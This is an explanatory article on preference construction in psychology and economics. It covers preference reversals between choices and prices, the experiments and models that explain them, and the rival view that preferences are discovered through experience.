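# Preference construction: whether eliciting preferences reveals or creates what people want

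## What a preference is and how one is elicited

Preference construction is the hypothesis that people often work out what they prefer while answering a question about it, instead of reporting a preference they already held. Psychologists began developing the idea in the late 1960s, after finding that the way they asked a question could change which option people ranked first. Most economists have instead assumed that each person already has a ranking of the options and that a well-designed question reveals it. A third view is that people have settled rankings of some options but not of others. The disagreement has practical consequences. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) discusses it in connection with surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a wetland, and with doctors who ask patients to choose between treatments.

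Suppose someone can play one of two gambles. Gamble A gives her a 90% chance of winning $10, and gamble B gives her a 10% chance of winning $90, so each pays $9 on average. She picks A. Later, a buyer asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, and she says $7 for A and $12 for B. She seems to prefer A when she chooses but B when she sets prices, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

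### The preference relation

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person says that she prefers x to y (in symbols, x ≻ y), that she prefers y to x (y ≻ x), or that she regards them as equally desirable (x ∼ y). The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as desirable as y, so it covers both x ≻ y and x ∼ y. A person doesn't have to fill in the questionnaire to have preferences; they are the answers she would give if she had to. The answers give only the order of the options, so "I slightly prefer x" and "I love x and hate y" are both recorded as x ≻ y.

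Economists call the answers a preference relation only if they meet two conditions. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. Someone who can rank tea against coffee but has no answer about tea against cocoa has incomplete preferences over the three drinks. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, must then like tea at least as much as cocoa.

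A utility function u gives each option a number so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). If a person ranks tea first, coffee and cocoa equal second, and water last, the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17 represent her preferences. So do 3, 2, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every preference relation on a finite set of options has a utility function. Their proof constructs one by assigning 1 to the least-liked options, 2 to the least-liked of the remaining options, and so on. In this example, water gets 1, coffee and cocoa get 2, and tea gets 3.

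The two conditions are also necessary. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. No numbers fit this cycle, because u(tea) would have to be larger than u(coffee), u(coffee) larger than u(cocoa), and u(cocoa) larger than u(tea).

Utility in this sense is shorthand for a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists treated utility as an amount of pleasure and derived preferences from it until Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that social scientists should confine themselves to the ranking.

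The definition rules out answers that people often give. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, lists several, including "I have no opinion" and "It depends on what my parents think". Leaving a question blank is also not allowed. A questionnaire with these rules will collect a complete set of answers from anyone who cooperates, including a person who had no view on half the pairs, so a complete set of answers is poor evidence that the person has complete preferences.

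### Why a utility function presupposes invariance

Writing the utility of option A as u(A) assumes that A's place in a person's ranking does not depend on how A is described or how the person is asked about it, because the function's only input is the option itself. Decision theorists divide this assumption into two principles. Description invariance holds if equivalent descriptions of the options give the same ranking, and procedure invariance holds if equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking. As Slovic notes, unless both hold, one cannot represent a person's preferences as maximizing utility.

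Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call two descriptions equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as versions of the same problem. They add that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same preference, a principle theorists usually build into the way they write down the options instead of stating it as a testable axiom. Rubinstein is an exception, because his definition of preferences includes an explicit "no order effect" condition, which requires that comparing x with y give the same answer as comparing y with x.

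A surgeon can describe the same operation by saying that 90 of 100 patients survive it or that 10 of 100 die. If a patient would accept the operation under one description and refuse it under the other, u(operation) would have to be both higher and lower than u(no operation). A theorist could remove this contradiction by treating "the operation, described by survivors" and "the operation, described by deaths" as separate options, each with its own number. But the surgeon wants to know what the patient thinks of the operation, and he could no longer learn that from the numbers.

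The two gambles raise the same trouble for procedure invariance. If a selling price means what it should, the seller is indifferent between the gamble and that sum of money. Put her choice and her prices together on that assumption, and she is committed to

$7 ∼ A ≻ B ∼ $12 ≻ $7,

where the last step says only that she prefers more money to less. That is a cycle, so no utility function represents her answers. Either her preferences are not transitive, or her price for a gamble is not the sum that she would treat as its equal when choosing.

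Procedure invariance is an ordinary requirement in the physical sciences. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compares it with weighing. Two objects can be compared on a pan balance or weighed separately on a scale, and the same one comes out heavier either way. People trust both instruments because each object has a definite mass that does not depend on how it is weighed. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that each person has a definite preference order that does not depend on how it is elicited.

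### Four methods of elicitation

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference. The later sections mostly cover four methods, and the table shows each one applied to the two gambles.

| Method | Question | Answer that counts as A ≻ B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of the two would you rather play? | A |
| Pricing | What is the least you would sell each one for? (Or: the most you would pay?) | A higher price for A |
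| Rating | How attractive is each one, from 0 to 20? | A higher rating for A |
| Matching | What prize would gamble B need to be exactly as attractive as A? | Any prize above the $90 that B really offers |

In matching, the experimenter leaves one value blank, and the person fills it in so that the options are equally attractive to them. If the blank is gamble B's prize, an answer of $120 implies that B at its actual prize of $90 is less attractive than A. The experimenter can then infer that the person would choose A over B without asking them to choose. Pricing is a special case of matching in which the person fills in the amount of cash that would be as attractive as the gamble.

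When people choose, they compare options directly, whereas when they price or rate options, they give each one a number and whoever reads the numbers makes the comparison. This affects which inconsistencies can appear. A single list of prices always gives a transitive ranking, even if the person made up every price, because numbers can always be put in order. Only pairwise choices can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Tversky and Kahneman make a related observation about how people think, which is that transitivity is likely to hold if they evaluate each option separately, and less likely if their evaluation of an option depends on what it is compared with. Choice also takes more questions, since ranking nine options requires nine prices but 36 pairwise choices.

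### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the concept of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better or worse off. He also wanted to stop relying on psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his proposal to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and to define preference by choice alone.

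In the simplest version, x is revealed to be at least as good as y if a person chooses x from a set of options that also contains y. For these inferences to be consistent with one another, her choices across sets must usually satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if she chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y and rejects x from another set containing both. A diner breaks the axiom if she orders fish when the menu offers fish and steak, but steak when it offers fish, steak and soup.

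Economists and philosophers still disagree about what a revealed preference is. Behaviorists read "she prefers x" as a summary of a pattern of choices that refers to nothing inside her head. Mentalists answer that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. They point to preferences that nobody could reveal by choosing, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another. Behaviorists can treat a stated preference as verbal behavior, and mentalists can treat it as a report of what the speaker finds when she looks inward.

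For a strict behaviorist, it hardly makes sense to ask whether a preference existed before anyone elicited it, except as a question about whether the new answer fits the pattern of earlier ones. The dispute about construction therefore requires at least a thin mentalism, in which a person can have a preference on a day when she chooses nothing. Most economists today hold some such view, according to the encyclopedia, and textbooks tend to describe preferences that way too. Osborne and Rubinstein, for example, call preferences a mental attitude and remark that one may have them about the paintings in a museum one will never visit.

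### Fixed values with noise

People sometimes give different answers to the very same question, and economists have a standard way to allow for this without giving up fixed preferences. In a random utility model, each option has a constant value v, and on each occasion the person acts on that value plus a random disturbance:

U(A) = v(A) + ε.

She chooses A if U(A) happens to be larger than U(B). Under the most common assumption about the disturbances, and with v measured in suitable units, the probability that she chooses A is

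P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B))).

If a person values A and B equally, she picks A half the time. If she values A one unit more than B, she picks it about 73% of the time, and if she values it three units more, about 95%. So a person with a definite ranking will sometimes contradict herself, mostly when choosing between options she values almost equally.

Noise of this kind goes in both directions, so it does not by itself explain why most people would shift the same way each time the experimenter changed the method. Tversky and Kahneman judged the actual departures from the theory "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". But the noise may be distributed differently in each method. A selling price can overshoot the worth of a cheap gamble by a lot but can undershoot it only a little, since nobody asks less than zero. Anyone who explains a one-way shift by noise therefore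 has to describe the noise in each method.

### Three umpires

In 1990, Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke, which Slovic quotes, to set out the possible views of an answer to a preference question. Three baseball umpires explain how they call balls and strikes. The first says, "I call them as I see them," the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

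Tversky and Thaler translate the joke into three views of values. In the first, values exist as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. In the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. In the third, people commonly construct their values in the process of elicitation. Tversky and Thaler thought the research best supported the third view. The textbook theory is close to the view of the umpire who calls pitches as they are. The *Preface* (2006) to a later collection, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, describes a similar view as dominant in social science, namely that people "have" preferences and consult a kind of internal menu before they choose.

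The joke leaves out an umpire who calls the obvious pitches as they are and makes up his calls on the close ones. He would represent the view that people have some preferences and lack others. The last umpire is also less radical than he may seem. He accepts that the ball crossed the plate at a certain height and denies only that it was a strike before he ruled on it. Similarly, someone who thinks that people construct their preferences can accept that they arrive with tastes, aims and memories, and deny only that these already amounted to a ranking of the two options on offer.

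### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject move quickly between claiming that people's answers vary with the question, that people had no preference before the question, and that the question caused the preference they ended up with. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

A person's answers can vary while her preference stays the same, just as thermometers under the tongue and in the armpit give different readings of the same body temperature. A person can also answer the same way every time without having a stored preference. Most people don't know 17 × 24 by heart, but they get 408 by any correct method. Similarly, a preference worked out on the spot need not depend on how somebody asked for it. One might even say that what the person already accepted settled the answer in advance, and that she just hadn't drawn the conclusion. The claim that no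 preference existed is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that she had not yet thought about the two options, or that nothing about her favored one over the other.

The claim that a question had a causal effect is different from the claim that it created a preference. A person with no preference may pick an option at random to finish the survey, in which case the question has caused an answer but no preference. A question can also change an existing preference, as when a remark about calories in a menu survey puts someone off her usual dessert.

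Each claim also needs its own evidence. Asking the same person in two ways can show that answers vary, as it did with the woman and the two gambles. Her $12 price for B could still be a biased report of a settled preference for A, or a number she made up because the buyer wanted one. Researchers could test whether the buyer's question gave her a preference for B by checking whether she later acted on it, for instance by trading A for B the next day, and whether people who had never had to name a price were less likely to make the trade.

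## The view that preferences are constructed when people are asked

Psychologists who hold that people construct their preferences begin with the limits of human calculation. To consult a complete ranking of jobs or surgical treatments, a person would need to have already settled how much salary makes up for a longer commute, or how much pain they would accept for another year of life. In 1956 Herbert Simon argued that people instead look for an option that is good enough. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson later described an "adaptive decision maker" who changes strategies to suit the task. She may start from a salient number and adjust it, consider only the most important attribute, ignore whatever the options have in common, or rethink the problem until one option looks better in every respect. Slovic concludes that she has no complete ranking to consult, and that her answer will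 depend on factors such as time pressure and how she is asked to respond.

He makes this claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. It doesn't extend to a preference for ten dollars over five, which the psychologists' own experiments take for granted.

The view is testable, because if people build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, an experimenter who knows how they build it should be able to predict how their answers will diverge when the question changes. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein made such a prediction before anyone had reported a preference reversal. In 1968 they noticed that people's choices between gambles, and their ratings of how attractive the gambles were, depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices people put on gambles depended mostly on the sums at stake. They reasoned that they could therefore design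 pairs of gambles in which a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

### The casino experiment

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, confirmed the prediction in the laboratory, with both buying and selling prices, and with people who played the gambles for real as well as people who earned an hourly wage. They then repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published the results in 1973. One pair of bets was as follows, with each chip worth 25 cents:

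- **Safer bet:** wins 12 chips with probability 11/12 and loses 24 with probability 1/12.
- **Long shot:** wins 79 chips with probability 2/12 and loses 5 with probability 10/12.

Both bets pay nine chips, or $2.25, on average. Each gambler first chose one bet and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

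Those two percentages are nearly the same, so knowing which bet someone had chosen barely helped predict which one she would price higher. The inconsistencies were also overwhelmingly in one direction. With an even split in the choices, roughly 43% of all the gamblers chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher, and at most about 6% did the opposite. Random errors of equal size in both directions would not produce that pattern.

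Economists took the result as a threat. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) ran experiments they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts that would have made the effect irrelevant to economics, including that people behave oddly when psychologists run the session. They offered special incentives, controlled for income and question order, let people declare themselves indifferent, tested whether sellers were bargaining, and had economists conduct the study. The reversals persisted. Other economists then raised the payoffs, or laid the money on a desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate somewhat. Reversals disappeared in some experimental markets with repetition and feedback, although Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, still observed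 them the first time.

A seller might ask for more than a gamble is worth to her. To discourage this, experimenters usually collect prices with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which Collins and James (2015) describe as one half of the standard comparison, the other half being a plain choice. The seller names her minimum price, and then a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least her minimum, she gets the money, and otherwise she plays the gamble. Her minimum doesn't affect the size of the offer, so exaggerating it can only make her turn down money she would rather have had.

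Some economists objected that this reasoning relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a person who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when each is mixed with the same third gamble. If people violate that axiom, their stated minimums might not be their true ones, and reversals would not be evidence against transitivity or procedure invariance. Experimenters can avoid this problem by drawing two gambles at random and letting the participant play whichever she priced higher, so that only the order of her prices matters. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, used this method, found the usual reversals, and concluded that violations of independence could not adequately explain them.

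### What a reversal implies

Let H be the safer bet, L the long shot, and c(H) and c(L) the lowest prices at which a person says she would sell them. Suppose she chooses H but prices L higher, like the woman who chose gamble A and then set prices of $7 and $12. If procedure invariance holds, her answers form the cycle c(H) ∼ H ≻ L ∼ c(L) ≻ c(H). If her preferences are transitive, at least one of her prices does not match her choices.

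She must have either overpriced the long shot, meaning that in a direct choice she would take c(L) in cash over L, or underpriced the safer bet, meaning that she would take H over c(H) in cash. If she had done neither, then L ≽ c(L) ≻ c(H) ≽ H, and she would have preferred the long shot, which she didn't. "Overpriced" and "underpriced" only compare a price with a choice, so they don't show which of the two is closer to what she really wants, if either is.

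### Whether choices or prices are to blame

One choice and two prices are not enough to tell which assumption has failed, so Tversky and colleagues also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash, X. They looked at people who had chosen H over L but priced L above X and H below it. Each of these reversals falls into one of four groups, depending on the two extra choices.

| L or X? | H or X? | Diagnosis |
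|---|---|---|
| L | X | A cycle: H ≻ L ≻ X ≻ H |
| X | X | Long shot overpriced |
| L | H | Safer bet underpriced |
| X | H | Both |

Between 40% and 50% of the responses were reversals. Of the reversals that the researchers could sort, only 10% were intransitive cycles, and nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. This counted against theories that explained reversals by giving up transitivity, as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had in 1983. But people could still have settled preferences. If their choices are nearly always transitive and the reversals come from how they set prices, perhaps choices reveal what people want and prices distort it.

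The three psychologists got a similar result when they replaced risk with delay. Participants chose between pairs of future payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time. About 15% of the reversals that the researchers could classify were cycles.

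Li and Loomes (2022) dispute that diagnosis in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. They used the same pair of payments, in pounds, and asked every question four times to allow for noise. To value each payment without pricing, they had participants choose between it and each of eleven immediate sums, from £400 to £1,400, four times. If a participant took the immediate sum in 12 of those 44 choices, the payment's inferred value was £1,150, and each further choice of the immediate sum lowered that value by £25.

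Of the 102 people Li and Loomes analyzed, 47 usually chose the earlier payment but priced the later one higher, and only one did the opposite. When Li and Loomes instead inferred values from choices between each payment and cash, 38 people still usually chose the earlier payment even though the later one came out as worth more, and two did the opposite. Pricing cannot explain those 38 cases, because they involved only choices. When Li and Loomes treated differences of £25 or less as noise, 29 people still showed this pattern and one showed its opposite.

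The 1990 method could miss such cases for two reasons. It used only those reversals in which X fell between the two prices, which were 104 out of 296 in the study of delayed payments. It also could not detect that someone had overpriced both options. Suppose a woman's choices against cash imply that the later payment is worth £925 to her and the earlier one £875, but she picks the earlier one when the two are side by side. She prices them at £1,250 and £1,150 respectively. If X is £1,200, it lies between her prices and she takes the cash over either payment, so the 1990 method records that she overpriced the later payment. If X had been £900, her choices would have formed a cycle. Most participants also overpriced both payments. Of the 102 participants, 84 priced the earlier payment above the value their choices implied, and 94 did so for the later one.

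Li and Loomes tested only one pair of payments, both hypothetical, so their result does not overturn the diagnosis for gambles. But the 1990 method also discarded just under half of the reversals in the gambling study, and it had the same limitation there. Li and Loomes also question whether choices should be the standard. The average value that people's choices put on the earlier payment implies a discount rate of 49% a year, while the average price implies 18%, which is closer to rates in ordinary economic life. People may price delayed payments sensibly but choose between them too impatiently.

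### Why the answer changes with the method

Slovic, Tversky and their colleagues attribute the overpricing of long shots to scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is expressed in the same units as the answer. Someone naming a price in dollars finds it easy to start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and adjust downward for the risk, usually by too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic observed in 1971 that choosing has no such natural starting point, so the size of the prize dominates prices but not choices.

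If compatibility explains preference reversals, they should become rarer when the prize is not money. In an experiment that Slovic describes, the rate fell from 41% for gambles with cash prizes to 24% for gambles with prizes such as a week's pass to every movie theater in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. But 24% is still a high rate, so compatibility can be only part of the explanation. The reversals over time also support compatibility, since they occur without any risk. David Schkade and Eric Johnson recorded how long people looked at each piece of information on a computer screen. People who produced reversals spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who produced none showed little difference.

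Asking people to choose introduces its own distortion. In experiments reported in 1975, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until the two were equally attractive. One pair might be two baseball players, one with the better batting average and the other with more home runs. In a later session, he asked the same people to choose between the options they had made equal. If the options were equally attractive, people should have chosen at random, but they tended to choose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important.

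Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic later generalized this into the prominence hypothesis, which holds that the most important attribute carries more weight in choosing than in matching. In one of their problems, people compared two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that program. Other groups did a matching task, in which one of the problem's four numbers was missing and they filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Some of them filled in the cost of the program that saved more lives, which was $55 million in the original problem. An answer below that implied that the program was not worth $55 million. Only 4% of the choices inferred from the matching task favored the program that saved more lives.

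This happens because a choice requires only a reason for taking one option, and "it saves more lives" is a good reason that is easy to defend to others, while someone who fills in a blank has to decide how many dollars a life is worth. The same difference can appear in surveys about the environment. When researchers asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer.

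Compatibility makes people overweight payoffs when they set prices, while prominence makes them overweight the leading attribute (for gambles, perhaps the chance of winning) when they choose. Either could produce the casino result. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2004 study that rejected each of several such hypotheses in isolation and favored a combination. To the extent that both mechanisms operate, both prices and choices give a distorted reading of a person's preference.

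Query theory is a proposed account of how people work out an answer when asked what they prefer. Johnson developed it with Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan to explain the endowment effect, in which owners ask more for an object than buyers will pay for it. In their account, owners and buyers ask themselves the same questions, such as what reasons there are for having the object and for not having it. They take the questions one at a time, and the first brings up more answers than later ones, partly because those answers make others harder to recall. Owners begin with the reasons for having the object, and buyers begin with the reasons against.

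To test whether the order of people's thoughts affects the price they name, researchers ask them to list their thoughts as they decide. Sellers tend to list points in the object's favor earlier than buyers do, but this might be because people who already value an object highly think of its merits first. Experiments that controlled the order provide stronger evidence. When researchers told sellers to consider the drawbacks first, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared.

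### Arbitrary but orderly prices

All of these mechanisms work on something relevant to the decision, such as a prize or a drawback. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to show that an irrelevant number could set people's valuations. In one of six experiments, they showed business students several products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median were willing to pay 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product.

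The prices were still orderly. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Someone who saw only these prices might have thought they came from stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues argue that, in general, an accident fixes the first valuation and people then keep later ones consistent with it. They report that experience with a good did not weaken the effect, and that market forces did not necessarily weaken it either. They conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not reveal what consumers truly prefer. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same three researchers, extends the argument to welfare economics. It argues that if people don't reliably know what they like, one cannot assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

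Later experimenters have often found smaller effects of this kind, and some have found hardly any. In a meta-analysis of studies of anchors and prices, the overall effect was moderate and weaker than the early papers had reported. The evidence that an irrelevant number can change a price is therefore stronger than the evidence that most of a typical price is arbitrary.

Only some of the students' preferences were arbitrary. A student who offered $30 for a keyboard was ranking it against $30, and the social security numbers changed such rankings. But they barely changed the ranking of the keyboard above the trackball. A student could have a firm preference between two products while having only a vague idea of how either compared with money.

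### How soon constructed preferences fade

If answering a question creates a preference, it matters whether that preference lasts. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a short commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. Bonnie's Best paid more and gave longer vacations, while Splendor offered a private office and a shorter commute. Afterward, they rated the features again. Students who had chosen Bonnie's Best now rated its advantages higher and its drawbacks less negatively, and their ratings of Splendor's features changed in the opposite direction. Those who had chosen Splendor showed the reverse pattern.

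Earlier experiments had shown that most of this shift happens before people announce a decision, so it is not simply an excuse made up afterward. Simon and colleagues think evaluations and decisions influence each other. A slight liking for one job makes its features look better, which strengthens the liking, until people prefer one offer enough to choose it with confidence.

A week later, the students' ratings of the features had returned to their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups. For the second pair, a score measuring how far the ratings favored the chosen job rose from 0.84 before the choice to 1.56 just after it, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. In the fourth group, which chose Bonnie's Best, ratings still favored that job much more than at the start, and the researchers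 had no clear explanation for this.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The students were not going to take any of the jobs, and they learned before the last set of ratings that the offers no longer existed, so they had little reason to keep thinking about the offers. People who regret buying a car, by contrast, may rebuild their opinion of it every time they drive it. The students also rated how important each aspect of a job was, and these ratings returned less fully to their original levels. Ratings for the aspects on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8, and had risen only to 4.75 a week later.

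Simon and colleagues regard the fading as useful, because a preference that someone exaggerated to settle one decision won't bind them in the next. They also found that the students' choices fitted their initial ratings, so making the decision had strengthened their preferences without reversing them. The students had constructed extra confidence in what they already preferred, and most of it soon wore off.

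### Why unstable answers do not prove that people lack preferences

It is possible to derive preference reversals from a model in which everyone has a settled ranking. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that each gamble has a fixed value u to the person, that she always chooses the gamble with the higher value, and that her prices are less accurate:

c(H) = u(H) + noise

c(L) = u(L) + K + noise

Here K is the positive amount by which people tend to overprice long shots, as scale compatibility predicts. If the safer bet is worth $9.50 to someone, the long shot is worth $9, and K is $3, she will choose the safer bet but, ignoring noise, price the long shot at $12. She has a definite preference for the safer bet throughout, but the bias in her pricing hides it.

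The model also implies that choices that are part of a reversal should be slower than others. Noise can most easily reverse the order of two prices when the gambles are close in value, and people take longer over close choices. In an experiment with 141 students, choices were slower for the usual kind of reversal, in which a person chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher.

In a second experiment, with 215 students, some groups ranked the gambles in blocks of six instead of pricing them. This should eliminate K, and the usual kind of reversal did become rare. But the students' choices hardly differed between groups, as one would expect if the choices reflected something more stable than the prices. Students took the safer bet 69% of the time in the group that set prices and 66% or 67% of the time in the groups that ranked.

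Someone who favors construction can point to findings the model does not explain. Without K, the two kinds of reversal should be about equally common, but in the ranking groups the opposite kind was more common. The cycles that Li and Loomes found among choices are harder to explain, because people who always chose by fixed values could not produce them, and random errors would not make them run so consistently in one direction. The model also assumes that choices follow a person's true values. The experiments cannot confirm this, and evidence for the prominence effect counts against it.

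The rate of reversals doesn't show how often people lack preferences, because researchers pick pairs of options that are hard to rank. The two casino bets had the same average payoff, and Li and Loomes selected their pair of payments partly because earlier participants had been most evenly divided over it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues included two pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, and only 2 of their 141 students chose a worse one.

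## The view that preferences exist and are discovered through experience

People often try something and find out that they were wrong about whether they would like it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) mention in *Preference Discovery* that one of them had avoided celeriac because she expected it to taste bad, but liked it when she finally tried it. If her preference had been nothing more than the negative opinion she formed whenever she saw celeriac in a shop, that opinion could not have been wrong. It makes more sense to say that she was disposed to like the taste all along and didn't know it.

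Some economists think the same is true of preferences in general, including preferences between gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that biased prices can hide a fixed preference. Their model does not explain how the person herself could find out what she prefers, but on the discovery view she does so through experience.

### The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott, who had helped run the 1979 experiments meant to discredit preference reversals, set out this view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* in 1996. He proposed that people discover their own attitudes, such as how much they dislike risk, in the same way that they discover facts about their surroundings. They come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice", in a phrase that Tufano (2008) quotes in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*

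If Plott is right, a person facing an unfamiliar choice already has a preference, but her first answers don't reliably reflect it. Anomalies such as preference reversals should be most common at first and become rarer when she has money at stake, gets feedback and can try again. Repetition without feedback should help much less. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates the independence axiom. Violations became less common with repetition when participants got feedback, but not when they didn't.

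Plott's discovered preference hypothesis gave economists a better reason to keep the theory of rational choice. In an earlier paper, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he had conceded that direct tests can reject the theory, but defended it on the ground that no alternative accomplished as much. With the hypothesis, he could say when the theory should hold and when it should fail. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, consider what the hypothesis implies for surveys that ask people to put a price on public goods. In Plott's view, the anomalies in such surveys are errors that experience would remove. But most people have never bought a public good such as a wetland, so they would be answering at the stage when their answers are least reliable.

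### Learning the task and learning one's tastes

Braga and Starmer distinguish two kinds of learning from experience. Institutional learning is finding out how the market or pricing procedure works, and value learning is finding out how much one likes something.

Suppose a woman would be content to sell a gamble for $8 but asks for $12, because she is used to haggling. After a few rounds she sees that a high price only loses her sales, and she asks for $8. She has learned nothing about her taste for gambling. Another woman asks for $12 because she expects to enjoy long shots. After playing several, she discovers that she hates losing and lowers her price to $8. An experimenter who sees only the prices can't tell the two women apart.

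The distinction matters because in most market experiments people can learn much more about the task than about their tastes. They see prices and find out whether they have traded, but they often don't play the gambles until the end.

### Markets that reduced preference reversals

Chu and Chu (1990) made participants lose money when their answers were inconsistent. If the woman who chose gamble A over gamble B but priced A at $7 and B at $12 meant what she said, she should be willing to buy B for $12, exchange it for A, and sell A for $7. She would end up with no gamble and $5 less. Economists call such a cycle of trades a money pump. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Chu and Chu forced participants through money pumps whenever their answers allowed it. Participants quickly learned to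 give answers that nobody could exploit, and they continued to do so with new pairs of gambles.

Later experiments make it doubtful that these participants were discovering their tastes. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because participants put lower values on long shots, which fits the diagnosis that they had been overpricing them. But Cherry and Shogren (2007) got similar results merely by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples. Such an explanation contains no information about how much anyone likes a gamble, so participants had probably learned a rule for keeping their answers consistent. Loomes and colleagues point out that, outside the laboratory, ordinary people rarely meet a transparent money pump except in a confidence trick.

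Cox and Grether studied repeated markets without money pumps. They used second-price selling auctions, in which the person who asks the least sells and receives the second-lowest ask. Over the rounds, preference reversals became less one-sided and, to a lesser extent, less frequent. This evidence is closer to what Plott's hypothesis requires, because the participants were only trading and seeing prices.

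Loomes and colleagues explain how such a market could correct errors. Let v be what a gamble is really worth to a seller, a the lowest price she asks for, and p the market price. Her mistake costs her something in two cases:

- **a ≥ p > v:** she asks too much and misses a sale that would have made her better off.
- **v > p > a:** she asks too little and sells for less than the gamble is worth to her.

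In both cases she has a reason to move her ask toward v. Loomes and colleagues call this market discipline, but it doesn't affect every seller. If the gamble is worth $5 to her, she asks $7 and the market price is $9, she sells at a profit and has no reason to notice that her ask was too high. Market prices depend on the sellers near the margin, so market discipline should remove anomalies from prices even if many other sellers keep making mistakes.

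Loomes and colleagues tested this on two anomalies, preference reversals and the gap between selling and buying prices. With repetition, the gap faded but preference reversals did not, even among the traders who determined the market price. John List found a similar contrast among sports card traders. The gap between buying and selling prices was smallest for the most experienced traders, but professional dealers sometimes valued a larger set of goods less than a smaller one. Experience removes some anomalies, but there is no general rule that it removes all of them.

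### Inherent preferences

Tastes, such as a liking for celeriac, support the discovery view better than auction prices do. In 2008 the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson argued that research on preference construction had neglected "inherent preferences", dispositions to like or dislike things that a person may not have tried yet. Someone could have been disposed to enjoy a touchscreen phone before any company had made one. A shop's display might affect which phone a customer buys, but if she returns it after a week because she can't stand typing on glass, the display is a poor explanation for her dislike.

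James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that constructed preferences can also be stable. People who work out an answer from the same considerations in the same way will get the same answer each time. They can also remember an earlier answer and reuse it. A shopper who has bought the same coffee for ten years might have discovered that she likes it best, or she might have chosen it on a whim and stuck with it.

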